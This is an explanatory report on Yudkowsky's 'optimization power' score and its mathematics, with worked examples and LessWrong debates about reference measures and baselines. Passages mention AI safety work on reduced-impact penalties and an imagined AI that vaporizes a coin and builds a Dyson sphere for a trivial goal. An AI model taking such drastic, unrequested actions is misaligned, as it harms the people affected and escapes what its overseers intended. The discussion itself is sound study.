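# Measuring optimization power by how improbable an equally good outcome would have been

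## What does the measure count, and where did it come from?

Optimization power measures how improbable it would have been to get an outcome at least as good by chance, given a ranking of the possible outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it in blog posts in 2008. Suppose a situation can end in eight ways, each equally likely if nobody interferes, and somebody brings about the second best. Two of the eight endings are at least that good, so chance would have done as well a quarter of the time, which gives a score of 2 bits. The arithmetic in the original proposal never gets much harder than this. The 2023 forum post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* introduces the idea with the same example.

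Most of the writing on the subject is in posts and comment threads on the forum LessWrong. People there use "optimization power" for the number, but also loosely for ability or effort. One reader, commenting on Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), admitted to thinking sloppily about power and effort for years. For clarity, this report calls the number the optimization score.

### The vocabulary, and an example with eight outcomes

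An outcome is one possible end state of the world, or of the part of it being studied, such as a final chess position or a finished car. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better. It may contain ties, since a chess player who cares only about winning ranks all winning positions equally. It doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another.

The reference measure, or default distribution, gives each outcome a weight, which is usually its probability in the absence of the optimizer. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, it can represent what we expect if we do nothing or if we take some default action. If all outcomes are equally likely, the measure reduces to counting them, but often they aren't. In a desert town, for example, tomorrow will almost certainly be dry whatever anyone does, so "dry" has nearly all the weight, and a wizard who claims to have prevented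 rain deserves very little credit.

The tail mass is the total reference weight of every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one achieved. The optimization score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the tail mass. A tail mass of one half gives 1 bit, a quarter gives 2, and each further bit halves the tail mass. Twenty bits is about one in a million (1 in 1,048,576). Yudkowsky used the logarithm because the raw fractions become extremely small. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

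The opening case, which is also useful for harder questions, has eight outcomes, X0 to X7. Each has a default probability of 1/8, and their utilities (explained below) run from 0 to 7.

| Outcome achieved | Utility | Outcomes at least as good | Tail mass | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X7 | 7 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| X6 | 6 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| X5 | 5 | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| X4 | 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| X3 | 3 | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
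| X2 | 2 | 6 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| X1 | 1 | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| X0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Information theory calls the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability its "surprisal" or "self-information", as a commenter pointed out under *Expected Creative Surprises*, another of Yudkowsky's posts. The optimization score is closely related, but it also depends on how the outcomes are ranked. Each of the eight outcomes in the table, including X0, has probability 1/8 and therefore a surprisal of 3 bits, while their optimization scores range from 0 to 3. The worst possible outcome scores 0 however rare it is, because everything else is at least as good.

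A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and the averages of these numbers rank uncertain prospects, usually called lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and most actions produce one. A commenter in the 2012 thread *Seq Rerun Aiming at the Target* gave the example of darts, where the triple-20 is worth the most, but a player of moderate accuracy does better to aim somewhere between the triple-16 and the bullseye, because the throw determines only the region where the dart will land. Utility and expected utility are both real numbers, but they are different kinds of quantity. The older post *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* assigns utility to outcomes and expected utility to actions.

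Suppose an action leads to X4 or X7 with equal probability. Its expected utility is 5.5, which places it between X5 and X6. A ranking of the eight outcomes alone places it only somewhere between X4 and X7.

The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. If the utilities 0, 1, ..., 7 become 100, 110, ..., 170, the same lottery averages 155, which is still between X5 (150) and X6 (160). Comparisons between lotteries stay the same, but ratios change. X6 has twice the utility of X3 on the old scale, but on the new one the utilities are 160 and 130, so calling X6 "twice as good" as X3 is meaningless. Yudkowsky's score for an achieved outcome avoids this problem because it uses only the preference order of outcomes, not their utilities.

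### The posts of 2008

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, warned readers that he was keeping the term "artificial intelligence" even though "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. Four years later, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, set out nearly all of the calculation. It puts a measure on the space of possible states, adds up the sizes of all the states that rank at least as high as the observed one, and divides by the size of the whole space. Some later discussions quote this post as the original description, and the dates support them, since he posted it on 13 September, six weeks before the better-known post.

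His example was a Toyota Corolla. The car contains something like 10^29 atoms, and almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms would be a vehicle of any kind. Even among working vehicles, most would suit a driver less well. For example, a car with the parts of its air conditioner jumbled is still a car, but it doesn't keep the driver as cool. Arrangements at least as good as a Corolla are therefore a minute fraction of the total, though they include faster, safer and more economical cars. In the terms of *Optimization*, the Corolla is optimized but not optimal, and an outcome like this can score very high even when much better ones are possible.

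The October posts approach the same quantity through a puzzle about prediction. In *Belief in Intelligence* (25 October 2008), Yudkowsky says he is too weak a chess player to tell Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, from an ordinary grandmaster by their moves. If he had to guess either player's next move, he would pick the best one he could see, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov was the better player was instead a belief that the final position would fall in the class of wins for Kasparov, and its strength was the probability he put on that class. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city can confidently predict that they will arrive, even though he cannot predict any of the turns.

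Several readers thought this less remarkable than Yudkowsky did. One observed that every control system behaves this way. A thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable, even when we can't predict when the heating will come on. Another noted that a pinball always ends up in the hole, and asked whether that made gravity a genius. These are fair objections to calling the phenomenon mysterious, but the thermostat seems to me to support the larger project, which was never about brains in particular.

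Another comment in the same thread brought in the missing consideration, the size of the target. Replying to the suggestion that nature optimizes for entropy, the commenter objected that this prediction amounts to being 99.9999% sure of landing in a class that contains 99.9999% of all states. Anyone can make predictions of that kind. By the arithmetic above, hitting so large a target counts for little more than a millionth of a bit. Predicting a destination is informative when the destination is narrow, so it is natural to measure how narrow it is.

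Yudkowsky's next post, *Aiming at the Target*, appeared on 26 October. In it he generalized from the Kasparov example, writing that if he believes someone is a powerful intelligence and knows something about their preferences, he will predict that they steer the world towards outcomes they rank highly, by whatever route. The same sentence appears almost word for word in the September post. *Measuring Optimization Power* followed a day later and proposed a numerical measure of this steering.

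### What the number was for

Yudkowsky wanted a measure that depends on results, not on the machinery that produced them. In *Optimization*, he recounts hearing a senior AI researcher suggest gauging a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint that people count lines of code as output when they should count them as resources used. Memory and processors are likewise resources that a system uses to get results.

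Defining optimization by its results covers natural selection, which has no brain, and projects with no single author. One reader objected that a car-builder's success depends heavily on the surrounding society, and Yudkowsky answered that this was one of his reasons for speaking of "optimization processes" instead of "optimizers". Building a nuclear power plant, for example, takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew. The definition also avoids the dispute over whether a machine is "really" intelligent. Yudkowsky argued that a mechanical process that can steer the future toward outcomes that rank high in its own preference ordering can do great harm or great good, and that refusing to call it intelligent would not help the people it harms.

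The measure leaves out the optimizer's machinery, including its method of search. A commenter on the October post compared a program that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest peak in a mountain range. The second task looks harder even if both targets are equally small. Yudkowsky replied that he was only integrating over a measure, not trying to describe how a space looks under one search method, because a problem that is easy for one mind may stump another.

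He did not expect anyone to compute the score for a real car or a real economy. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he compares it to two other ideals that nobody can carry out exactly: Bayesian updating, which means revising the probability of every hypothesis as evidence comes in, and choosing the action with the highest expected utility. He thinks all three give people a "gold standard" for judging the cruder methods they actually use. One commenter asked whether the metric was any use at all. Bayes' rule is useful partly because it makes clear which assumptions a conclusion rests on, and a formula for optimization can be useful in the same way, even if nobody ever computes it for 10^29 atoms.

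Yudkowsky also did not mean the score as a measure of intelligence, although he introduces it as the foundation of his "Bayesian view of intelligence" before correcting himself to "optimization power" in the same sentence. When the economist Robin Hanson asked in the comments how this differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals, Yudkowsky answered that he did not directly equate intelligence with a number of bits in some arbitrary domain. A reader called Nominull had objected more bluntly in September that on such a definition a man becomes much less intelligent when he loses his limbs. Yudkowsky replied that the man becomes less powerful. He described intelligence as the efficient use of time, computing resources, senses and limbs to optimize, and by the end of October he had added that it must work across many domains.

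### The two inputs

The score requires a preference ordering and a reference measure. Yudkowsky labels them (A) and (B) at the start of the October post, and most later disputes concern one or the other.

The preference ordering is sometimes easy to identify. Chess players want to win, and drivers want cars that run. It is harder for natural selection, because one gene variant can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, so none ranks highest. Yudkowsky accepted that a system is not optimizing while it goes around such a cycle. In a comment on the September post, Hanson raised the more general worry that an observer with enough freedom in choosing the preferences could describe any behaviour as the successful pursuit of something. Yudkowsky replied that the supposed preferences have to help predict what happens next.

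The reference measure probably causes more trouble, although it looks less problematic. The September post refers to the volume of the state space and a random selection from it, which suggests counting the possible arrangements. The October post also allows counting, but then describes the measure as giving the "unoptimized probabilities", the chances of each outcome with no optimizer at work. The two readings agree in the eight-outcome example because all the outcomes there are equally likely. Suppose instead that X7 would have happened about half the time anyway. An agent that brings about X7 still scores 3 bits by counting, but only about 1 bit by the unoptimized probabilities.

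## How is the score calculated, and how does it behave?

When the possible outcomes are finite in number and carry equal weight, finding the tail mass amounts to counting, and the optimization score is:

score(x) = log₂( number of possible outcomes ÷ number that rank at least as high as x )

Putting the larger number on top removes the need for a minus sign. In the eight-outcome example, 8 − i outcomes rank at least as high as Xi, so its score is log₂(8 ÷ (8 − i)). Each step up the ranking adds more to the score than the one before. Moving from X0 to X1 reduces the number of outcomes that rank at least as high from eight to seven and adds 0.19 bits, while moving from X6 to X7 reduces it from two to one and adds a full bit.

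When the weights differ, a probability replaces the count:

score(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome that ranks at least as high as x)

Here P is the reference measure. For a continuous range of outcomes, an integral replaces the sum, and if the weights don't total 1, one divides by their total. Suppose again that X7 would happen half the time anyway, and that the other seven outcomes have a probability of 1/14 each. X6 then has a tail mass of 1/2 + 1/14, or 4/7, and scores 0.81 instead of 2. The formula doesn't specify how to choose the weights.

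In an unfinished forum post, *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), Alex Altair calls this quantity "absolute optimization" and explains it in percentiles. The state at the 50th percentile of the default distribution has 1 bit, and the state at the 75th has 2. By the same rule, the state at the 99.9th percentile has about 10.

An action with uncertain results has no single outcome to score. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, its score is the average over its possible outcomes:

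expected score(a) = sum over all x of (probability of x under action a) × score(x)

An action's expected score is the average of its possible outcomes' scores, weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome. Each outcome's score is still calculated from the default distribution. An action that leads to X4 or X7 with equal probability has an expected score of (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2 bits, the same as an action that is certain to lead to X6. It is doubtful that the two deserve the same score, since a ranking of outcomes alone doesn't determine how the gamble compares with X6.

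A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* arrived at much the same formula by thinking about a machine that solves a puzzle with eight states, of which one is best, one is second best and six tie for last. The machine scores 3 bits when it reaches the best state and 2 when it reaches the second best. If three runs reach the second-best state twice and the best state once, they average 2.33 bits. But if the machine reaches the best state 9,999 times in 10,000 over the long run, its expected score is almost 3 and those three runs were bad luck. The commenter suggested calling the score of a single result "optimization pressure exerted" and keeping "optimization power" for the expected score.

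### Order, ties and bounds

Changing the outcomes' utilities doesn't affect the score as long as their order stays the same. For example, squaring the utilities 0, 1, ..., 7 or raising the utility of X7 to a million leaves every score unchanged, because the same outcomes still rank at least as high as each Xi. But someone who ranks the eight outcomes in the opposite order would give X7 a score of 0, so the score depends on both the outcome and the ranking.

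Ties also affect the score, because the tail includes outcomes that rank equal to the one achieved. If only strictly better outcomes counted, the best outcome in any finite example, such as X7, would have an empty tail and an infinite score. Including ties means that a tie for first place lowers the highest possible score. If the utility of X6 rises from 6 to 6.99, the scores don't change, but if it rises to 7, X6 ties with X7 and X7's score drops from 3 bits to 2. If an agent is indifferent among all eight outcomes, they all score 0, so it can't optimize anything.

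Altair gives an example with ties in the middle of the ranking, in which three fair coins are flipped and the results are ranked by number of heads. Three heads scores 3 bits. Four of the eight possible sequences have at least two heads, so a sequence with exactly two scores 1 bit. One head scores 0.19 bits and no heads scores 0. In general, N heads from N coins scores N bits, and fewer heads score less, often much less. With ten coins, ten heads scores 10 bits and nine heads about 6.5.

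Many goals have only two ranks, success and failure. For these goals, every success gets the same score, set by the default probability of success, and every failure gets 0. The wiki summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2012 thread that reposted Yudkowsky's article for discussion, describes the measure as how improbable it is that the goals would be fulfilled without the process. That is exactly right for two-rank goals, but the summary treats all goals as if they were of this kind.

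The maximum score can be very low. One commenter on the 2008 article imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere (a vast structure around a star that collects its energy) to power endless checks that the coin is gone. Its score is still slightly less than 1 bit, because there was already about a 50% chance that the coin would not come up heads. The score correctly measures how improbable the result was, but not how much the AI changed the solar system.

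A tail mass can't exceed 1, so the lowest possible score is 0, which goes to the worst outcome. This makes the score a poor record of damage. Suppose X6 was about to happen and somebody's blunder turned it into X1. X1 still scores 0.19 bits, which suggests a small achievement even though the blunder made the outcome worse.

Altair's remedy is to compare two states. His "relative optimization" is the score of the later state minus the score of the earlier one, or equivalently:

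relative optimization = log₂( tail mass of the earlier state ÷ tail mass of the later state )

Going from X6 to X1 now counts as −1.81 bits. Staying in the same state counts as 0, undoing a change reverses the sign, and successive changes add up. The original score is the special case in which the starting point is the worst state. These properties assume the same default distribution for both states. Altair acknowledges that expectations might shift between the two times, in which case the properties need not hold.

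### The score of a random draw

A process that does no optimizing still averages more than 0 bits, because the score is never negative and so no low scores cancel the lucky results. If one of the eight outcomes comes up at random, the average score is the mean of the eight individual scores. They sum to 8.70 bits, so the mean is about 1.09 bits.

For n equally likely outcomes without ties, the average score of a random draw is log₂ n − log₂(n!) ÷ n. This rises with n towards a limit, from 0.5 bits for two outcomes to 1.09 for eight and 1.40 for a hundred. The limit is the average for a continuum of outcomes without ties. In that case, the tail mass t of a random draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, since a tenth of all draws land in the top tenth, a hundredth in the top hundredth, and so on. Averaging −log₂ t over that interval gives 1 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. Ties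 lower the average. It is 0.82 bits for the three coins, and never more than about 0.53 for a goal with only two ranks, whatever the chance of success.

Random scores vary widely around these averages. In the continuous case, half of all random draws score more than 1 bit, a quarter more than 2, and about one in a thousand more than 10. With discrete outcomes or ties, the chance of scoring at least b bits may be smaller than 2⁻ᵇ but is never larger. A score of about 1 bit is therefore expected without any optimization, while 20 bits would be very unlikely.

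An action that guarantees a better-than-average outcome can have a lower expected score than an action that changes nothing. In the eight-outcome example, guaranteeing X4 gives a utility of 4, compared with a default average of 3.5, but its expected score is exactly 1. An action that changes nothing has an expected score of 1.09, because its results follow the default distribution.

Altair noticed part of this in a footnote, where he observes that a randomly chosen state has an even chance of beating the 50th percentile, so the "default" amount of optimization is in some sense one bit. He is unsure about this, because it seems to him that an average state should have zero and the worst state a negative number. He compares it to voltage, where only the difference between two points has physical meaning and people pick one point to call zero. That is a reasonable defence of the score as a bookkeeping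 device, as long as people compare scores with each other or with the random average and don't read 0 as "no optimization".

### Do scores add up?

Scores add across independent systems, which the commenter with the puzzle-solving machine listed as one of the measure's "nice properties". Suppose there are two independent copies of the eight-outcome example, giving 64 equally likely pairs of results, and someone achieves X6 in one and X4 in the other. Two outcomes are at least as good as X6 and four are at least as good as X4, so 2 × 4 = 8 pairs are at least as good in both copies. The tail mass is 8/64, so the joint score is 3 bits, the sum of 2 bits for X6 and 1 bit for X4. The scores add because the probabilities of independent events multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

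The rule "at least as good in both" does not rank all the pairs. It can't compare X7 in the first copy and X0 in the second with the reverse, because each pair is better in one copy and worse in the other. Altair requires every two states to be comparable, since otherwise we can't tell whether a process deserves credit for getting above one of them. A full ranking of pairs has to specify how much gain in one system makes up for a given loss in the other.

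The obvious way to compare pairs of outcomes is to add their utilities. Suppose both copies end in X6, for a total of 12. Scored separately, they get 2 + 2 = 4 bits. But six pairs have a total of at least 12: X6 with X6, X7 with X5 in either order, X7 with X6 in either order, and X7 with X7. The joint score is therefore log₂(64 ÷ 6), or about 3.4 bits. It is more than half a bit lower because X7 with X5 now counts as equally good, although X5 is worse than X6.

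| Results in the two copies | Separate scores, added | Pairs with at least the same total utility | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X7 and X7 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| X6 and X6 | 4 | 6 | 3.42 |
| X7 and X5 | 4.42 | 6 | 3.42 |
| X4 and X4 | 2 | 28 | 1.19 |
| X7 and X0 | 3 | 36 | 0.83 |

The joint score never exceeds the sum of the separate scores in this table. The same holds for other ways of combining the two rankings if the default results are independent and doing at least as well in both systems never makes a pair rank lower, because the joint tail contains every pair that is at least as good in both, and usually some others. The gap widens with more copies. If ten copies all end in X6, their separate scores sum to 20 bits, but their joint score is only about 12.5 bits if their utilities add. For anyone who cares about total utility, adding the separate scores therefore overestimates the joint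 score, except in special cases such as a perfect result in every system.

The two copies also have to be independent in the default distribution. If they would always have ended the same way without anyone's help, then X6 in both has a tail mass of 1/4, and the joint score is 2 bits under either rule.

Adding scores causes a different problem when one machine runs repeatedly. The commenter pointed out that a puzzle-solver which always reaches the best of eight states scores 3 bits on the first run and 6 bits over two, and found it odd that using the machine twice should make it stronger. For three runs that reach the second best, second best and best states, the comment gives 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 bits. This equals log₂(512 ÷ 4), because 4 (2 × 2 × 1) of the 512 possible combinations are at least as good in every run. The total is a sensible measure of the work done, but a measure of the machine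 itself should be an average per run, which the expected score provides.

Expected scores also add over independent systems if we count only combinations that are at least as good in every system, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The commenter wasn't sure of this. If we instead add the systems' utilities, the expected score of the combination is less than the sum of the expected scores, for the same reason as before.

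### Infinite spaces

Most outcomes get finite scores even when outcomes vary continuously. Suppose the outcome is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and higher is better. A result of 0.5 scores 1 bit, 0.75 scores 2 bits and 0.999 scores about 10 bits. Each exact number has probability zero, so its surprisal would be infinite, but the score uses the probability of getting that number or higher.

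The exception is the single best point, 1. No other outcome ranks as high, so its tail mass is zero and its score is infinite. When a reader of Altair's draft asked how to handle events that have probability zero but happen anyway, Altair accepted the infinite score. He thought it matched intuition, because landing exactly on the extreme point would be infinitely surprising. The infinity causes no problems for real measurements, which have limited precision. For example, a result known only to lie within a millionth of the top gets about 20 bits. In a theoretical model, the infinity can still cause problems, because any action with a positive chance of hitting the best point exactly, even one in a billion, has an infinite expected score no matter how badly it usually does.

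An endless list of better and better outcomes causes a more basic problem. Suppose the outcomes are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with larger numbers better. They can't all be equally likely, because their probabilities must add up to 1, and equal probabilities would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity otherwise. Counting the outcomes at least as good as a given one doesn't help either, because there are infinitely many of them, out of infinitely many in total.

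Suppose we calculate the scores for a list that stops at some large number N, and then let N grow. If larger numbers are better, the score of a million shrinks towards 0, because nearly all the numbers on the list are eventually larger than a million. The same happens to the score of every other fixed number. If smaller numbers are better, every score grows without limit.

A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a practical case of this, the search for the shortest program that performs some task. The space contains every possible program, and nobody knows how much of it the search must cover until the searcher has solved the problem. If programs are strings of binary digits and one counts all strings up to some maximum length, raising the maximum by one digit roughly doubles the space. This adds about one bit to the same short program's score, although nobody has done any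 more work to find it.

Unequal weights avoid the problem. If the numbers 1, 2, 3, ... have default probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and larger is better, then the number n has a tail mass of 2 to the power −(n − 1) and scores n − 1 bits. Every outcome has a finite score, and scores have no upper limit. However, many other weights are possible, and they would give different scores.

A ranking that goes down forever causes less trouble. It has no worst outcome, so no outcome has to score exactly 0, but the default probabilities still add up to 1 and scores approach 0 towards the bottom. Another reader asked Altair how a limit on probability could limit how bad the states get. He replied that it doesn't. An ordering shows only which states are worse than others, not how bad they are.

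### Negentropy and entropy

Yudkowsky suggested calling the measure the "negentropy" of a system relative to a preference ordering. Negentropy means negative entropy, or how far a system is from maximum disorder. In thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system doesn't fall, so lowering the entropy of one part must raise it elsewhere by at least as much.

His example is a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. It is set to 1 or 0, you don't know which, and you force it to 1 whatever its previous setting. This removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch, and the second law of thermodynamics requires you to put at least that much entropy somewhere else, for instance by radiating a single photon of waste heat into space. Total entropy doesn't fall, but you care a great deal about the switch and not at all about the photon. If the two settings were equally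 likely by default, the saved world has a tail mass of one half and scores 1 bit.

Yudkowsky says that optimization moves entropy out of the variables somebody cares about and into variables they don't, and that this works only because preferences divide the world this way. If people cared about their waste heat as much as about the things they were trying to change, he argues, the second law of thermodynamics would prevent them from ever optimizing. One reader asked whether another mind might ignore the switch and see a "photon maximiser" that had hit the switch by accident. The formula allows this. If outcomes are ranked by photons, the operation's score depends on how likely the photon was by default.

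Another reader couldn't see how the logarithm of a tail probability could be a negentropy. Altair explains in a footnote that it is the negentropy of the macrostate "at least as good as x", where a macrostate is a set of detailed states grouped under one description. In the eight-outcome example, someone who knows nothing about the result has 3 bits of uncertainty. Learning only that it is at least as good as X6 leaves two possibilities, or 1 bit. The score of X6 is the difference, 2 bits.

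When the default probabilities are unequal, the score is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, but in general it is no longer a difference of entropies. If we rule out every outcome worse than x and rescale the remaining probabilities to total 1, the KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the default one is exactly the score of x.

The score differs from Shannon entropy, which is the average surprisal over a whole distribution and stays the same if outcomes swap places in the ranking. The default distribution over X0 to X7 has an entropy of 3 bits, since each outcome has a surprisal of 3 bits, but its average optimization score is only 1.09. Replacing a certain X7 with an even gamble between X4 and X7 raises the entropy from 0 to 1 bit but lowers the expected score from 3 to 2.

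The optimization score is the surprisal of a single event, that things turn out at least as well as x. *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010) also connects surprisal with desirability, but in the opposite direction. Its probabilities describe what a system itself tends to bring about, so more probable events count as more desirable, and utility rises with the logarithm of probability. The optimization score uses probabilities from a world without the optimizer, so the outcomes an optimizer wants most are often the least probable.

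## Which outcomes count as possible, and how likely is each without the optimizer?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, imagined an agent that has to print a whole number and prefers smaller numbers, so it prints 0. If the printer allows ten digits, there are 10^10 possible printouts and only one as good as 0, so the optimization score is about 33 bits. If it allows twenty digits, the score is about 66 bits. The agent does the same easy thing both times, and the score doubles only because there are more numbers it could have printed.

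Armstrong credited the point to Tim Tyler, a LessWrong commenter, who had a similar example with prime numbers. The smallest prime above a million is 1,000,003. Finding it scores 29.9 bits if the candidates are all the whole numbers from a million to a billion, and 39.9 bits if they run to a trillion, even though nobody would start looking near a trillion. The search for the shortest program has the same problem. One example, from the comments under *Measuring Optimization Power*, is a program that compresses the human genome. Raising the size limit from 1 gigabyte to 10 adds about 72 billion bits if every program counts equally.

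The list can also contain things that could never happen. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed a list made up of "the laws of physics continue unbroken" and a huge number of different ways of breaking them. If all the entries have equal weight, anything that prefers the laws of physics to hold appears to be an extremely powerful optimizer. Suppose we add eight impossible outcomes to the eight-outcome example, all of them worse than X0. The score of X6 rises from 2 bits to 3, because two outcomes in sixteen are now at least as good. If the impossible outcomes are all better than X7, the score instead falls to 0.68 bits. A default distribution that gives the impossible outcomes zero probability removes both distortions, even if they stay on the list.

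When outcomes vary continuously, the usual substitute for counting is a uniform measure, which gives equal weight to equal intervals. The result depends on which variable the intervals are measured in. Suppose a drive of 100 kilometres takes between one and two hours, so that the average speed is between 50 and 100 km/h, and a driver who wants to arrive early averages 75. Half the range of speeds is at least that fast, which gives 1 bit. At that speed the drive takes 80 minutes, and a third of the range from 60 to 120 minutes is at least that short, which gives 1.58 bits. The outcomes rank in the same order either way, but a uniform measure over time weights them differently from a uniform measure over speed.

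### Equal weights

Equal weights are hard to fault when something in the situation makes the outcomes equally likely, as a thorough shuffle does for the order of a deck of cards. The deck has 52! possible orders, so someone who restores the original order scores about 226 bits.

Most situations have no equivalent of the shuffle to set the probabilities, so the result depends on how finely one divides up the outcomes. For a physical system, one natural choice is to treat each microstate, an exact arrangement and motion of its atoms, as an outcome. Liquid water has vastly more microstates than ice. Melting 18 grams of ice raises its entropy by about 22 joules per kelvin, or roughly 2 × 10^24 bits, so an agent that prefers ice to water scores about that much by putting 18 grams of water in the freezer. This takes no skill, yet the score is far higher than anyone could get at cards or chess.

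One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested using a Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to outcomes that a short computer program can generate. This works even when the list of possible outcomes is endless. It also improves the printer example, because 0 is about as simple as a printout can be and so has a large default weight. Printing it scores only a few bits, however many digits the printer allows. But the weights depend on the programming language, and simple outcomes aren't always the ones that happen by default. For example, a sorted deck of cards has a short description, but shuffling almost never produces that order.

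A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. Unequal weights can express this by making "have a taco" less likely by default in the desert. But the commenter thought that finding the right weights was then "the entire problem", because somebody who already knows how much rarer tacos are in deserts knows most of what the measure was supposed to reveal. That is a little too pessimistic, because a default probability may be easy to estimate by watching what usually happens, even without knowing how the optimizer works.

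### The world without the optimizer

Yudkowsky's "unoptimized probabilities" are those of a world with no optimization at all, while the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* removes only the process being measured. The two baselines can give very different scores. If Toyota had never existed, another company would probably be selling a car about as good as the Corolla, so removing only Toyota gives it a score close to zero. This narrower baseline is suited to measuring what Toyota contributed. The broader one is better for measuring how optimized the car is. With no optimization of any kind, including natural selection, there would be no cars or drivers, so the score would be enormous.

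Even the narrow comparison can be unclear. In 2014 Altair asked what it would mean for an optimization process to be absent. Its matter might be gone, or present but inactive, or the process might never have existed. He found absence easier to imagine for an AI in a black box than for evolution or a forest fire.

Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012) offers a precise way to define the world without an optimizer when the optimizer is a computer program. The paper seeks a penalty that would discourage an AI from changing the world too much. In its setup, one AI writes the source code for a second and sends it down a wire, where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. The world without the second AI is the world in which the erasure happens, so nobody has to imagine atoms vanishing, and the probabilities in that world are ordinary conditional probabilities. But they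 include whatever people would do about the erasure. If the engineers found an empty file and ran the program again, the default outcome would be much like the actual one.

Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, describes a similar problem in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He imagines playing Go, thinking carefully and playing well. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he plays badly, dies or vanishes, so his side would be more likely to win without him. If Shin would win 99% of the time, Filan's own victory scores about 0.014 bits, although he was plainly optimizing for a win. The title refers to a kind of thought experiment in moral philosophy, such as one in which a woman decides to shoot someone and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot if she had decided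 not to. She seems responsible even though she couldn't have done otherwise.

One commenter wasn't sure that the Go example works. If Filan cared only about his side winning, playing instead of letting Shin play was a mistake, and a low score is reasonable. If he wanted to win by himself, he was optimizing for a different goal. This is a good reply to Filan, but the score can't handle that second goal well. In a world without Filan, he can't win by himself, so the goal's default probability is zero and achieving it scores infinitely many bits.

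Armstrong had noticed a more general form of this difficulty in 2012. A final state of the world includes whether the optimizer existed, so "X6" covers two kinds of world, one with the optimizer and one without. When we say that X0 to X7 are equally likely by default, we are talking about worlds without the optimizer. If the optimizer exists and always brings about X6, then a world that contains both the optimizer and X0 is impossible, and it is unclear why its X0 should count as the same outcome as the X0 that had a probability of 1/8. Armstrong concluded that we need a coarse description, one that groups together worlds that are alike apart from the optimizer.

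*The mathematics of reduced impact* suggests grouping worlds by a huge number of measurements, such as the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage in every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. Armstrong admits that this might put very different worlds in the same group, or separate worlds that people would consider virtually identical.

The optimization score requires less than his penalty does. The penalty compares how likely each kind of world is with and without the AI, so every world needs a counterpart. The tail mass requires only a ranking that covers worlds with and without the AI. If we rank worlds by how tidy a certain room is, a tidy room with a robot in the corner ties with a tidy room without one, so we don't have to match the two worlds separately. The difficulty remains when the ranking refers to the optimizer itself, as it does when Filan wants to win by his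 own moves. An agent that prefers every world where it exists to every world where it doesn't would score infinitely many bits just by existing.

### Doing nothing

Another option is to suppose that the agent is present but does nothing. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that somebody who turns $1,000 into $1,000,000 should score higher than somebody who already had $1,000,000 and did nothing. Comparing each person's final balance with what they would have had by doing nothing distinguishes the two, whereas counting possible bank balances doesn't, because they end up with the same amount.

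There are several ways to define what would have happened without the optimizer, and people who want AI systems to have few side effects have studied them most closely. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews the proposals. One is to compare the outcome with the agent's starting state, but then an agent that starts up at night and prefers daylight would get credit for the sunrise. Another is to compare the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted. If an AI is trained with a penalty for departing from that world, it has a reason to undo things it has already done, even when undoing them is harmful. This problem doesn't arise when the comparison is only used to measure a result.

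Another possible default is that the agent acts normally until now and then stops. Naiff and Goel repeat a standard objection to this, in which a self-driving car is about to enter a bend and will crash if it does nothing. Suppose an uncontrolled car would stay on the road once in 1,024 times. Then getting round the bend scores 10 bits, and so does every later bend of the same kind, so a routine drive with a hundred bends adds up to 1,000 bits. If the default is instead that the car never acted, it would still be in the garage, and the comparison would include none of those crashes.

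Inaction is a poor baseline when doing nothing is the skilful choice. A doctor who rightly decides against an operation produces the default outcome, and if that outcome was certain, the score is 0. It is also unclear what inaction means for many systems. Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string for an AI that produces text, but natural selection and forest fires have nothing comparable.

### Random outputs

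In reply to Altair's 2014 questions, a commenter proposed replacing the optimizer's output with noise. An AI in a sealed box with a 1-gigabit network connection could send any of 2^(10^9) signals each second. If all of them are equally likely, the resulting futures form the default distribution. For a person, one could use every possible combination of nerve signals down the spinal cord.

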